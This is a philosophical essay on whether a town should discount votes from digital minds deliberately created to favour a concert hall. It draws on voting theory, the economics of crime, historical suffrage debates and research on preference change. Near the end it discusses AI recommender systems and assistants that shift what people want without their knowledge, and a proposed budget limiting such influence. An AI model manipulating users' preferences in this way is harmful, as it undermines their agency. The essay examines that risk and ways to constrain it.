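The literature on adaptive preferences is more useful if the designers also made Mira content to go without something she needs. Suppose that, to save money, they plan to delete her after the vote and have made her perfectly happy about it. Shulman and Bostrom think that ordinary software practices, applied to digital minds, could produce enormous numbers of such lives, as developers keep replacing mature minds that could have lived for a long time with newer, more profitable versions. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if dying young is a great loss to someone who could have lived long, or is unfair when others live out long lives, these minds might have an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life or to other compensation.

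Mira's cheerful acceptance would be poor evidence against that claim, because her makers would have produced it whether or not deletion was bad for her. An official who disbelieved her would then have a reason to give her more, as with the brick carrier. Her acceptance would still not be adaptive in Elster's sense, but this matters little if Dorsey is right that the problem in such cases is the harm, not the adaptation.

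The official would need some idea of what is good for a mind like Mira's, and human standards could mislead. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds may not need physical housing or transport and may not face disease or biological ageing, so a tiny income might not deprive them of anything. Some philosophers judge how well a being is doing by whether it fulfils its telos, its purpose or essential nature. Shulman and Bostrom say that a digital mind's telos might come from its creator's intentions or from the process that shaped it. If it came from the creator's intentions, this standard would be useless as a check on designers, because a mind made to work for a week and then vanish would count as flourishing if it did so.

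Doubting what Mira says about deletion gives no reason to doubt what she says about the hall. The two questions would overlap only if the town voted on deletion itself. Suppose somebody created fifty minds to support a law that let owners delete them at will. An official could refuse to treat their votes as evidence that deletion does them no harm, and would have a reason to oppose the law for their sake. The official would have to answer the usual objections to paternalism, but discounting the votes would at least benefit the minds that cast them.

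### Cheap creation and a fixed discount

Suppose the town decides to discount the new minds anyway and gives each of them a weight of d, where an ordinary resident has a weight of 1. With N new minds, the meadow has 60 points and the hall has 40 + dN. The hall wins when

40 + dN > 60, or d > 20 / N

Fifty minds therefore win only if their weight is above 0.4, and at a weight of 0.1 they lose 60 to 45. But the hall's supporters can still win at any positive weight d by creating more than 20/d minds.

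| Weight of each new mind | Smallest number that wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 201 |
| 0.01 | 2,001 |
| 0.001 | 20,001 |

Chang's objection to merely discounting bigotry was that a large enough majority would still win. The objection is stronger here, because the side that wants to win also decides how many minds to create. If the other side leads by L votes and each new mind costs c, victory costs about

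L × c / d

If engineered preferences get a tenth of the weight, winning with them costs ten times as much, but a tenfold fall in the cost of making a mind cancels the effect. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be quick and easy to copy exactly wherever there is hardware to run them, and they note that the price of computing has historically fallen enormously. Baum says mass production could be as simple as copying and pasting software onto new hardware.

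Shulman and Bostrom also think the number of digital minds could grow exponentially until something else limits it. If the number doubles at regular intervals, each tenfold cut in the weight delays the hall's victory by a little more than three doublings. Even a weight of one millionth would delay it by only about twenty doublings.

The designers could also make each mind care more. If every new mind wants the hall s times as strongly as a resident wants either option, and the town measures strength of preference, the hall wins when

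d × s × N > 20

If the minds get a weight of 0.1 but have preferences ten times as strong, twenty-one of them are enough again. The town could prevent this by putting everyone's preferences on the same scale from 0 to 1. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that such methods don't account for how complex a mind is, so they may give a digital thermostat as much influence as a person. The hall's supporters could then save money by building the simplest minds the rules allow.

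No fixed weight above zero is therefore safe if enough new minds can be made. The weight would have to be zero, or fall as their number rose to keep their total below 20. A weight of zero is much easier to defend for bigotry than for Mira's love of music. A bigot loses nothing he had a claim to when officials ignore his wish to expel his neighbours. But if they ignore Mira's preference completely, they also ignore fifty residents' harmless interest in hearing music. The town could avoid part of this problem by giving the new minds no vote on the hall but still counting their enjoyment when it decides what to provide for them. It might then keep the meadow but still owe them somewhere else to listen.

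## Denying weight in order to remove an incentive

The town might have a reason to ignore Mira's preference even if nothing is wrong with it. If the votes of created minds count, anyone who wants to win a vote has a reason to create minds. If the town announces beforehand that it will ignore such votes, creating minds to cast them achieves nothing, so perhaps nobody will do it. This argument depends on what other people will do, not on what Mira wants or how she came to want it.

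Hare, Kaplow and Shavell similarly suggested that refusing to satisfy prejudice might lead people to give it up. But they hoped to change the people who hold the preference, whereas the town wants to influence people like Mira's makers, and Mira herself would go on loving music.

### Offenders' gains

Economists have long disagreed about whether a criminal's gain is a gain to society. Gary Becker, whose 1968 model of crime most later economists have followed, thought it was, and measured the net harm of a crime as the victim's loss minus the offender's gain. Suppose each speeding trip costs other people $100. One driver would gain $30 by speeding, and another, who is late for an important appointment, would gain $150. If the police caught every speeder, a fine of $100 would stop only the first driver. Becker would approve, since the second trip produces a net gain of $50. If drivers' gains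 do not count, the second trip is a loss of $100, and the fine should be above $150 to prevent it.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that society places any positive value on what offenders gain from murder, rape or arson. He allowed for odd exceptions, such as an arsonist whose fire warms the neighbouring houses, but thought them too rare to matter. Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, quotes the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who say that if offenders' gains did not count, society would want more deterrence, perhaps even complete deterrence, and therefore heavier penalties and more effort to catch offenders.

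Stigler left out these gains because society considers them illicit, not because counting them would encourage crime. Leaving them out does not in itself deter anyone, since a burglar who keeps a stolen ring doesn't care whether an economist counts his pleasure in it. But Mira's makers want her vote to have weight, so a town that gives it none takes away what they were after, which is more like confiscating the ring.

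The economist David Friedman, whom Miceli also quotes, objects that analysts who begin by sorting people into the deserving and the undeserving have assumed their conclusions. If benefits to bad people don't count, rules against bad people are automatically efficient. The town would make the same mistake if it began by deciding that created minds don't count and then concluded that the public wants the meadow. It needs an independent reason to object to what the makers did, such as the sixty meadow supporters' claim to an equal share in the decision.

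Miceli adds that who counts as the offender depends on how the law assigns rights. When a rancher's cattle stray into a neighbour's crops, the law could protect either the farmer or the rancher. Similarly, if the town has never forbidden anyone to create voters, Mira's makers have broken no rule, and they could say that the sixty are trying to take away a freedom the makers already had.

### Expensive tastes

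Egalitarian philosophers have discussed a different way of using preferences to obtain a larger share. Suppose a government wants everyone to have the same level of welfare. Ronald Dworkin imagined a man, Louis, who deliberately trains himself to need very old claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as other people are with ordinary food. The government would have to give Louis extra money. Dworkin thought this was a reason to equalise resources instead of welfare.

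As *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015) explains, several egalitarians replied that Dworkin had confused the distinction between resources and welfare with the distinction between luck and choice. Arneson's *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989) favoured equal opportunity for welfare, which leaves Louis responsible for a taste he chose. G. A. Cohen also refused to subsidise expensive tastes that people choose to develop, but he would subsidise a man who cannot afford photography and could not help loving it.

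These arguments are mainly about responsibility, but a government might also worry that paying for expensive tastes would encourage people to acquire them. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, points out that people would have little to gain by doing so. If everyone reaches a welfare of 10 on $100 and Louis comes to need $200 to reach the same level, full compensation only returns him to 10. A utilitarian government might even give him less than before, if each extra dollar now does him less good than it would do others. Kaplow does see a milder problem in that people who expect compensation may take less care to avoid acquiring expensive tastes by accident.

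A third party could have a much stronger incentive to engineer preferences. Suppose a wine merchant secretly conditions a thousand people to need claret. Compensation leaves those people no better off than they were, but the merchant sells them all claret at public expense. Under Cohen's test, they would still be entitled to compensation because they did not choose the taste. Mira likewise did not choose to love music, so her claim stands, and a town worried about incentives should charge her makers for the cost.

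### Illegal evidence and copied candidates

American trial courts exclude evidence that the police obtained by violating a defendant's constitutional rights. If officers search a flat illegally and find a stolen painting, the jury may never hear about it, even if nobody doubts it was there. In a note about rights, Goodin describes this exclusionary rule as a strategy for enforcing constitutional limits, not as part of the right itself. Someone can have a right against random searches without having a right to keep true evidence out of court, and the state might enforce the first right by punishing the officers instead.

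The exclusionary rule is the closest of these precedents to ignoring Mira's vote. Courts disregard reliable evidence that the police obtained illegally, so that the police gain less by breaking the law. However, the rule benefits the defendant, whose rights the police violated, while ignoring Mira's vote would burden her, although she may be her makers' victim. The rule can also hurt innocent people, such as the next victim of a burglar who goes free, but unlike Mira, the excluded evidence has no interest in being considered.

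A rule like this also has to change what people do. Officers who only want to recover the painting may search the flat even if they can never use it as evidence. Similarly, a company that can profit from Mira's work may create her whether or not she can vote.

Voting theorists have studied how to make copying useless. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition called independence of clones. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. The condition requires that adding clones of a candidate not change who wins, except that one clone may replace another.

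The Borda count, which gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival, violates this condition. With only two options, the meadow beats the hall by 60 to 40. The hall's supporters then propose a second hall, identical except for an uglier roof. Everyone likes it slightly less than the first hall, and it gives these scores:

| | Meadow | Hall | Hall with uglier roof |
|---|---|---|---|
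| From 60 meadow supporters | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| From 40 hall supporters | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

The first hall now wins, although there are no new voters and nobody has changed their mind. A rule that compares the options two at a time would still choose the meadow, which beats each hall by 60 to 40.

Tideman's condition shows that a procedure can make copies useless without treating them as defective. But it concerns candidates, not voters, and a building plan is not harmed by being ignored. Applying the condition to the town's voters would also make no sense, because all sixty meadow supporters rank the options the same way. Merging voters who agree would leave those sixty with one vote between them, and the forty hall supporters with one as well. A rule against copied voters has to depend on who made them as well as how similar they are.

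### Mass-produced support

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Otherwise, whoever can make the most voters will win. They also expect that rights such as freedom of reproduction will need adjusting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign finance laws may limit the speech of billionaires and corporations.

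They give two reasons for limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, neither of which depends on the copies' moral status. A limit would reduce the incentive to make such copies, and it would contain the consequences if somebody made them anyway.

Only the second reason applies directly to Mira. Her makers have already created her, so ignoring her vote cannot deter them. If the town had no rule when they created her, it could pass one today to deter future makers and still count her vote in full. If it already had a rule, ignoring her vote would show future makers that the town enforces it. The town may be tempted to relent because fifty minds who would enjoy the hall now exist. Makers who expect it to relent will create such minds despite the rule.

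The argument from incentives is therefore strongest when people know about the rule in advance and believe it will be applied. If every potential maker believes this, nobody creates minds to win votes, and no mind is harmed by being ignored.

### A cap on each maker's minds

A fixed discount on each new mind fails if the makers can create enough of them. The town could avoid this by capping the group instead. Suppose that all the minds made by one party share a total weight of c, and that none of them counts for more than one resident. If there are N minds, and N is at least c, each has a weight of c/N. The hall's total is then

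40 + N × (c / N) = 40 + c

The number of minds the hall's supporters create cancels out, so the hall wins only if the cap, c, is greater than 20. With a cap of 10, the meadow wins 60 to 50. If the town measures strength of preference, the cap must also limit the group's total strength.

Bostrom and Shulman do not propose this formula, but they suggest that closely related AIs might share some rights and responsibilities, for instance over intellectual property or reputation. The cap would extend that idea to political influence.

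A safe value for c is hard to find. If the residents had preferred the meadow by only 51 to 49, any cap above 2 would let the makers win. A small cap prevents the makers from engineering a landslide but still lets them decide close votes.

The makers could also split into several parties. If k parties each create enough minds to reach the cap c, the hall gets 40 + kc. With a cap of 1, twenty-one parties would be enough, and each of the hall's forty supporters could register as a party.

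To prevent this, the town could make created minds share their maker's vote. The forty supporters and their fifty minds would then have 40 points between them, or about 0.44 each if they shared equally. The meadow would win by 60 to 40 however many minds the supporters made. The makers would also bear some of the burden, because each mind they created would dilute their own votes. A foreign government has no vote in the town, so its minds would have no vote to share.

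Any version of the cap could be unfair to minds that nobody created for political reasons. Suppose a company makes a million minds to do ordinary work, and they live in the town for decades and come to disagree about most things. With a cap of 10 for each maker, together they would have no more influence than ten residents. The town would also have to make sure the rule did not apply to human families and political movements.

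### The cost to the created mind

The main objection to all these rules is that they penalize Mira for what her makers did. She broke no law and could not have prevented her own creation. Many societies once restricted inheritance by children born outside marriage, partly to discourage their parents' conduct, and those laws now seem unjust for much the same reason.

One answer is that an innocent person can lose something without being punished. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen painting may have to return it to its owner. If the hall's supporters gained extra votes that reduced the sixty's equal share, Mira's innocence may not entitle her to keep her vote. But nobody owned her vote before she did, and she could lose all influence over the laws she lives under, which is a much greater loss than a painting. The comparison supports ignoring her vote on the hall better than it supports denying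 her any vote at all.

The town could also leave Mira's welfare claim intact and pay for her to hear concerts elsewhere, unless only this hall would satisfy her. But that may be expensive if there are many minds like her. Bostrom and Shulman think a universal safety net, such as a basic income, would require limits on the reproduction of digital minds in the short run. The town could instead require makers to pay for their minds' upkeep, but the makers might not have enough money.

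Another possibility is to count Mira's vote and penalise her makers. Stigler says that a fine's deterrent effect depends roughly on its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as much as a certain fine of $100. If the hall is worth $1 million to its supporters and they have a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter them. The penalty should also increase with the number of minds created. Stigler observes that if a thief will lose a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Similarly, a flat fine for creating voters gives the makers no reason to stop at twenty-one. If Mira's vote still counts, the makers also get their hall, so rich enough supporters may treat the fine as a building cost.

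Preventing the creation of such minds would avoid most of these problems, because no existing mind would lose a vote. But enforcement could be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that has full access to a computer, reports whether it found a crime and then discards its memories of the inspection. The inspector's source code could be public so anyone could check how it works.

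Even good inspectors might miss some computers, and makers could work in places the town does not control. So the town would still need to decide in advance what to do about illegally created minds, and make that decision known to potential makers.

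## Keeping the filter away from ordinary human preferences

The main objection to a filter on engineered preferences can start with a couple who want a concert hall, and who have ten children and fill the house with pianos in the hope that the children will one day vote for the hall. If the town ignores Mira's vote because somebody shaped her wants on purpose, it has to explain why it counts the votes of people whose parents did much the same.

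1. The filter discounts a preference if someone deliberately gave it to a mind in order to change a collective decision.
2. Some parents raise large families for a cause, some churches and parties teach the young partly to gain supporters, and propagandists try to change what adults want before they vote.
3. A rule applies to everyone who fits its description.
4. The filter therefore discounts a good many ordinary people.

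One reply is that a filter on strategic engineering wouldn't discount most children's religious preferences, since most parents pass on their religion because they think it is true and good for the child. But motives are often mixed, and an official would have to pry into many homes to decide whether a mother taught her son to pray for his sake or for the church's. The reply also doesn't help the ten children with the pianos.

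A better reply is that parents have little control over the result. Suppose each child has a 70 per cent chance of sharing the parents' politics and otherwise votes the other way. On average, ten children then add seven votes to the parents' side and three to the other, a net gain of four after about eighteen years. Overturning a lead of twenty votes would take more than fifty children, whereas Mira's makers needed only twenty-one minds and could copy them quickly.

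This is a good reason to worry less about families than about factories. However, it concerns how dangerous the method is, not whether something is wrong with the preferences it produces. A propagandist with a large, trusting audience might be closer to Mira's makers than to the couple.

### Paternalism and disenfranchisement

Officials who discount what someone wants can wrong her by paternalism, if they do it for her own good, or by disenfranchisement, if they take away her share in a decision for the sake of other people. A filter on strategic design mainly risks disenfranchisement, because nobody claims that Mira would be better off with a meadow.

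The safeguards that Khader and Enoch offer against paternalism are of little use here. If Mira talks her wants over and endorses them knowing where they came from, she has answered anyone who doubts that concerts are good for her, and that could end a paternalistic discount. But the sixty object that her makers have too large a share of the vote, and her endorsement doesn't address that. A discount imposed for the sake of others may last as long as those others feel threatened.

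The two wrongs often occur together, because people can more easily take away a vote if they believe it never really belonged to the voter.

### Voters with no will of their own

In eighteenth-century England, only people with freehold land worth at least forty shillings a year could vote in county elections. The jurist William Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, defended property qualifications by saying that very poor people "are esteemed to have no will of their own". He argued that if they could vote, somebody rich or cunning would control their votes and so gain more than a fair share of influence over the election.

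Suppose a landlord has nine tenants who vote as he tells them, while his neighbour owns a small farm and controls only his own vote. The landlord then controls ten votes, but if the tenants lose theirs, he and the neighbour have one each. The argument about counting makers twice has the same form, with created minds in place of tenants. Blackstone's case for disenfranchising the tenants is not paternalistic, because he wanted to protect independent voters rather than the tenants.

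Blackstone accepted that if everybody could be expected to vote freely, every member of the community should have a vote, however poor. His premise about dependence was also partly true, as later evidence from open voting shows. But his remedy denied the tenants a vote and left the landlord with the power to evict them. It also left influence over elections unequal, because a rich man could vote in every place where he had enough property, and Blackstone approved of that. A tenant who defied his landlord could prove that he had a will of his own only by acquiring land.

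The same reasoning extends easily from one group to another. In 1776 the Massachusetts politician James Sullivan proposed that everyone who was not a dependant in law should have a say in ordinary legislation, because a beggar cares about his own liberty as much as a prince does. Property would matter only in decisions about public money. John Adams replied in a letter of 26 May that men without property mostly vote as directed by some richer man "who has attached their Minds to his Interest". He argued that dependence was as much a reason to exclude these men as to exclude women and children, so Sullivan had no grounds for admitting the men and keeping the others out.

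Adams meant this as a warning. He predicted that women, boys from the age of twelve and every penniless man would demand votes. But someone who thinks that women should vote can accept his comparison and draw the opposite conclusion about poor men. Adams also had the more attractive idea of making land easy to acquire, so that fewer people would depend on others.

### Wives who would vote like their husbands

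Some arguments against votes for women appealed to their interests rather than their wishes. In his essay *Government* (1824), James Mill argued that a country could deny the vote to anyone whose interests were plainly included in someone else's. He thought this was true of children and of almost all women, whose interests he considered part of their fathers' or husbands'. According to Lange (2015), some American opponents of women's suffrage later added that it would only double the electorate, at greater expense and with no new value.

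John Stuart Mill took the opposite view from his father, James Mill. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he responded to the prediction that women would vote as their male relatives told them to by writing, "If it be so, so let it be." He expected great good if women thought for themselves and no harm if they did not.

Mill's reassurance holds as long as dependent voters are spread evenly. If a hundred men divide 60 to 40 and each has a wife who copies his vote, the result is 120 to 80 and the same side wins. But if ten of the sixty and thirty-five of the forty have such wives, the smaller side wins by 75 to 70. Mira's makers would ensure that all the new voters were on their side, so Mill's reassurance does not extend to created minds.

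Mill's main argument for women's suffrage applies to created minds. He held that people need political rights less to govern than to avoid being misgoverned, and that women would need the vote even if it were right for men to have authority over them. A created mind whose owner can edit or delete it needs protection at least as much. Mill also considered it an injury in itself for the law to declare a woman "not entitled to a preference" about the most important human concerns.

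In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill argued that men had deliberately shaped what women wanted. Men wanted willing slaves rather than forced ones, he wrote, so they used "the whole force of education" to teach women submission. He concluded that women's apparent consent was poor evidence that the arrangement was just. He added that many women did not consent, and that thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote.

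Mill distrusted women's contentment but still wanted their votes to count. A filter on all engineered preferences would have given women less say because of what men had done to them. A filter on strategically engineered preferences might not have applied to them at first, since men had no electoral reason to shape the preferences of women who couldn't vote. Once women could vote, it would have applied to any woman whose politically ambitious father had raised her to support his party.

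### What the secret ballot can and cannot do

Britain let voters who depended on landlords or employers keep the vote, and protected them by making the ballot secret in 1872. As The Gazette's *The Ballot Act 1872* explains, voters had until then declared their choice in public, and newspapers could print it. Tenants and workers who defied a landlord or employer risked losing their homes or jobs. The Journal of Liberal History's *The Ballot Act receives the Royal Assent* adds that the Second Reform Act of 1867 had given the vote to skilled workers in the towns, who seemed especially open to this pressure. John Stuart Mill and other opponents of secrecy thought that public affairs should be conducted openly.

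The secret ballot makes it hard to check whether people have voted as told, but it didn't stop bribery at once. Parliamentary commissioners reported in 1880 that it had let many voters take bribes from both sides, as PoliticsHome's *Secrets of the ballot box* recounts. Their one hope was that a briber now "had no proof that his money was not being wasted". In 1883 Parliament also limited what candidates could spend.

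The evidence from Chile is more encouraging. Many rural workers there lived on a landlord's estate, often for generations, and before 1958 the landlord could tell them how to vote. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2006) found that places where such ties were common had supported right-wing parties much more strongly than other places had. After Chile introduced the secret ballot in 1958, the difference disappeared.

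Control over votes had also given landlords a reason to acquire more land and workers than farming alone would justify. Robinson and Baland (2011), in *The Political Value of Land*, estimated that political benefits made up 25 per cent of the value of Chilean land before the reform. These landlords were gathering voters much as Mira's makers manufactured them. The reform removed their incentive to do so without taking away anybody's vote.

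A secret ballot would help Mira if her makers threatened to delete her unless she voted for the hall, but it can't change a love of music they have already given her. Chilean landlords had to watch their workers vote because the workers might have wanted something else. Mira's makers don't need to watch her, and they might even run a copy of her beforehand to see how she would vote.

Giving more people the vote doesn't solve the problem either, because Mira's makers could create another mind for every new voter. It does dilute a landlord's influence, since he can't produce more tenants at will. If he controls nine votes, his share falls from 9 per cent in an electorate of a hundred to 0.09 per cent in an electorate of ten thousand.

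### Five limits on the filter

English law had rules against manufactured voters. A landowner could give someone a freehold shortly before an election, on a secret promise to return it afterwards. The *Commentaries on the Laws of England* list several countermeasures. The recipient of such a gift could not use it to qualify to vote, but the promise was void, so he kept the land. Each house could qualify only one person to vote. Voters also had to have held their land for twelve months, unless they had acquired it in certain ways that were harder to arrange for an election, such as inheritance or marriage.

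None of these rules required an official to decide whether a voter had a will of his own. They suggest some of the following limits on a filter for created minds.

**The welfare claim should be separate from the say over the target.** Mira would lose her vote on the hall but keep her claim to music, much as the false freeholder lost his vote and kept the land. If the filter reached the ten children with the pianos, they would keep their full claim to schools and hospitals but lose their votes, so this limit would reduce the injury without preventing it. It would also leave Mira's welfare to people she cannot vote out. James Mill thought that women's interests were safe with their husbands, and John Stuart Mill's reply to his father applies here too.

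**A cap on a group's combined weight** works against mass production without requiring anyone to judge a single mind. The rule of one vote per house had a similar purpose. The cap would miss a propagandist, who did not create his audience and may have shaped each listener only a little. It would also discount people who disagree with their group. If the town gave the ten children a combined weight of 3, each would count for 0.3. The three who had rebelled against their parents would count for 0.9 in total, although nobody could say that they were repeating their parents' votes.

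**Announcing the rule before anyone makes a mind** stops a council that is about to lose a vote from then declaring its opponents indoctrinated. It also lets a religious minority know before the count whether its votes will be discounted. But advance notice does not make a bad rule fair, as the forty-shilling voting qualification shows. It dated from the reign of Henry VI, so people had about three centuries' notice of it. Advance notice also creates a practical problem, because minds that already exist when the town announces its rule keep their full votes. Makers who hear that a rule is coming therefore have a reason to make minds sooner.

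One option is to forbid officials from inspecting what a mind believes or wants. They could still ask who made it, when, and how many others the same maker had produced. This would protect believers and dissidents from officials who dislike their opinions, but not from rules that have the same effect indirectly. If one religion encourages large families, a cap on families reduces its members' influence even though no official asks about their faith.

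The ban would also make strategic engineering harder to prove, since the best evidence against Mira's makers is that all fifty of their minds want the hall. The town could avoid needing that proof by barring every new mind from voting on questions that were already under discussion when the mind was made. Mira could then vote on later questions but not on the hall. The rule would also bar a mind made to do accounts from voting on the hall, and it would not stop makers who planned far enough ahead.

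**Exempting humans outright** is the only one of the five options that protects everyone in the original objection, including the children with the pianos and the propagandist's audience. It is simple and keeps the filter out of churches, schools and homes. However, it misses deliberate tampering with humans. The eleven hypnotised residents' votes for the hall would all count in full, and a designer who knew about the exemption could save the cost of making minds and engineer people's preferences instead.

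A human exemption also conflicts with Bostrom and Shulman's principle that equal minds have equal status whatever their origin. A defender can reply that the exemption concerns voting rules, not moral worth, and that humans are slow to raise and hard to program. These are good reasons at present, but they support treating slow and unpredictable minds differently from fast and predictable ones. A digital mind that took twenty years to grow up and often disagreed with its maker would be denied the exemption only because it was not human. John Stuart Mill objected to such presumptions even when they were true of most of the people they covered, because they were unjust to the exceptions.

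The town could come closer to equal treatment by requiring every mind to exist for eighteen years before it votes. Human voters already meet this condition, and copying minds the week before an election would add no votes to it. Adams observed that a voting age of twenty-one excludes a man who is three days short of it, and that societies accept this because they can only govern by general rules. But a digital mind might be mature on its first day and would then spend eighteen years under laws it had no part in making. A patient maker could also create many minds and wait eighteen years for them to vote.

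### Humans shaped by design

The human exemption is most convincing if people largely form their own wants, but they may not. Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, starts from the familiar argument that governments cannot avoid influencing choices. A cafeteria display can sway what customers take, as it did with Joe. Kniess points out that if the display stays the same for years, it may also change what they like. Pension rules, schools and labour laws can shape wants in the same way, and he calls the result preference architecture.

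One of Kniess's examples is religious education in state schools. The government has to decide whether children attend unless their parents object, or only if their parents ask, and either choice may affect how many grow up religious. If it chooses knowing this, it is hard to say which group of children has the engineered preferences. Kniess considers the reply that social influence cannot make people's ends inauthentic, because otherwise nobody would have authentic ends. He does not dispute this, but he thinks a government that will shape future preferences needs a better justification than people's current preferences.

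He proposes that governments promote goods useful for almost any plan of life, such as health and wealth, and let citizens settle conflicts between these goods by democratic debate. He admits that this looks somewhat circular, since earlier policies shaped the preferences of the citizens who debate how to shape preferences. He answers that free discussion gives the policy legitimacy and can itself change people's minds. If the government discounted the preferences of citizens whom its schools had influenced, it would exclude them from the debate that is supposed to keep it in check.

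AI systems make deliberate influence easier and more personal. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) warned that systems that recommend songs or videos can change what users want as well as predict it. They distinguished mere preference change from permissible change and from manipulation, and suggested that the difference depends partly on people's preferences about how their preferences form. A woman may be happy for a friend to argue her into supporting the hall but object to an app that influences her without her knowledge.

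This gives a human voter a protection that Mira lacks. The woman held her view about secret persuasion before the app began influencing her, so its designers did not shape the standard by which she judges them. If she learns what happened and disowns her new enthusiasm, an official can respect that without overriding her. The protection is weaker if she has used the app since childhood, because it may also have shaped her view of persuasion.

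Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider it implausible to stop AI systems from influencing what people want, and propose limiting the influence instead. They cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users, in which changing the posts people saw altered the emotions they expressed. Changing the emotions people express is quite different from changing what they want, but the experiment shows that a platform can affect a very large population without presenting any arguments.

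Their limit compares a person's expected preferences under an AI system with those the person would be expected to have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. Write Δ(t) for the distance between the two at time t. The system must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

where B is a budget for total influence and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. Suppose a resident would rate the hall at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an assistant raises this by 0.01 a week. The gap is 0.01 in the first week and 0.10 in the tenth, and the ten gaps add up to 0.55. A budget of 0.5 would therefore stop the assistant in the tenth week, even if δ allowed a gap of 0.2.

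Somebody has to choose the baseline. An assistant that sways people no more than a skilled human canvasser does would pass if the canvasser is the baseline, but might fail against a different one. Kanwal and Tran also concede that comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, since intervention may restore their agency. And a small permitted influence, like a small cap on created minds, can still decide a close vote, because the few residents it needs to sway may already have been almost undecided.

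This approach has the advantage of restricting the system while leaving every resident with a full vote. It also relies on evidence that officials might be able to get. The town could withhold the assistant from some residents at random to learn how much it changes people's preferences on average. The same experiment would not show which of the hall's supporters would otherwise have preferred the meadow, so an official who wanted to discount the engineered votes would have to guess whose they were.
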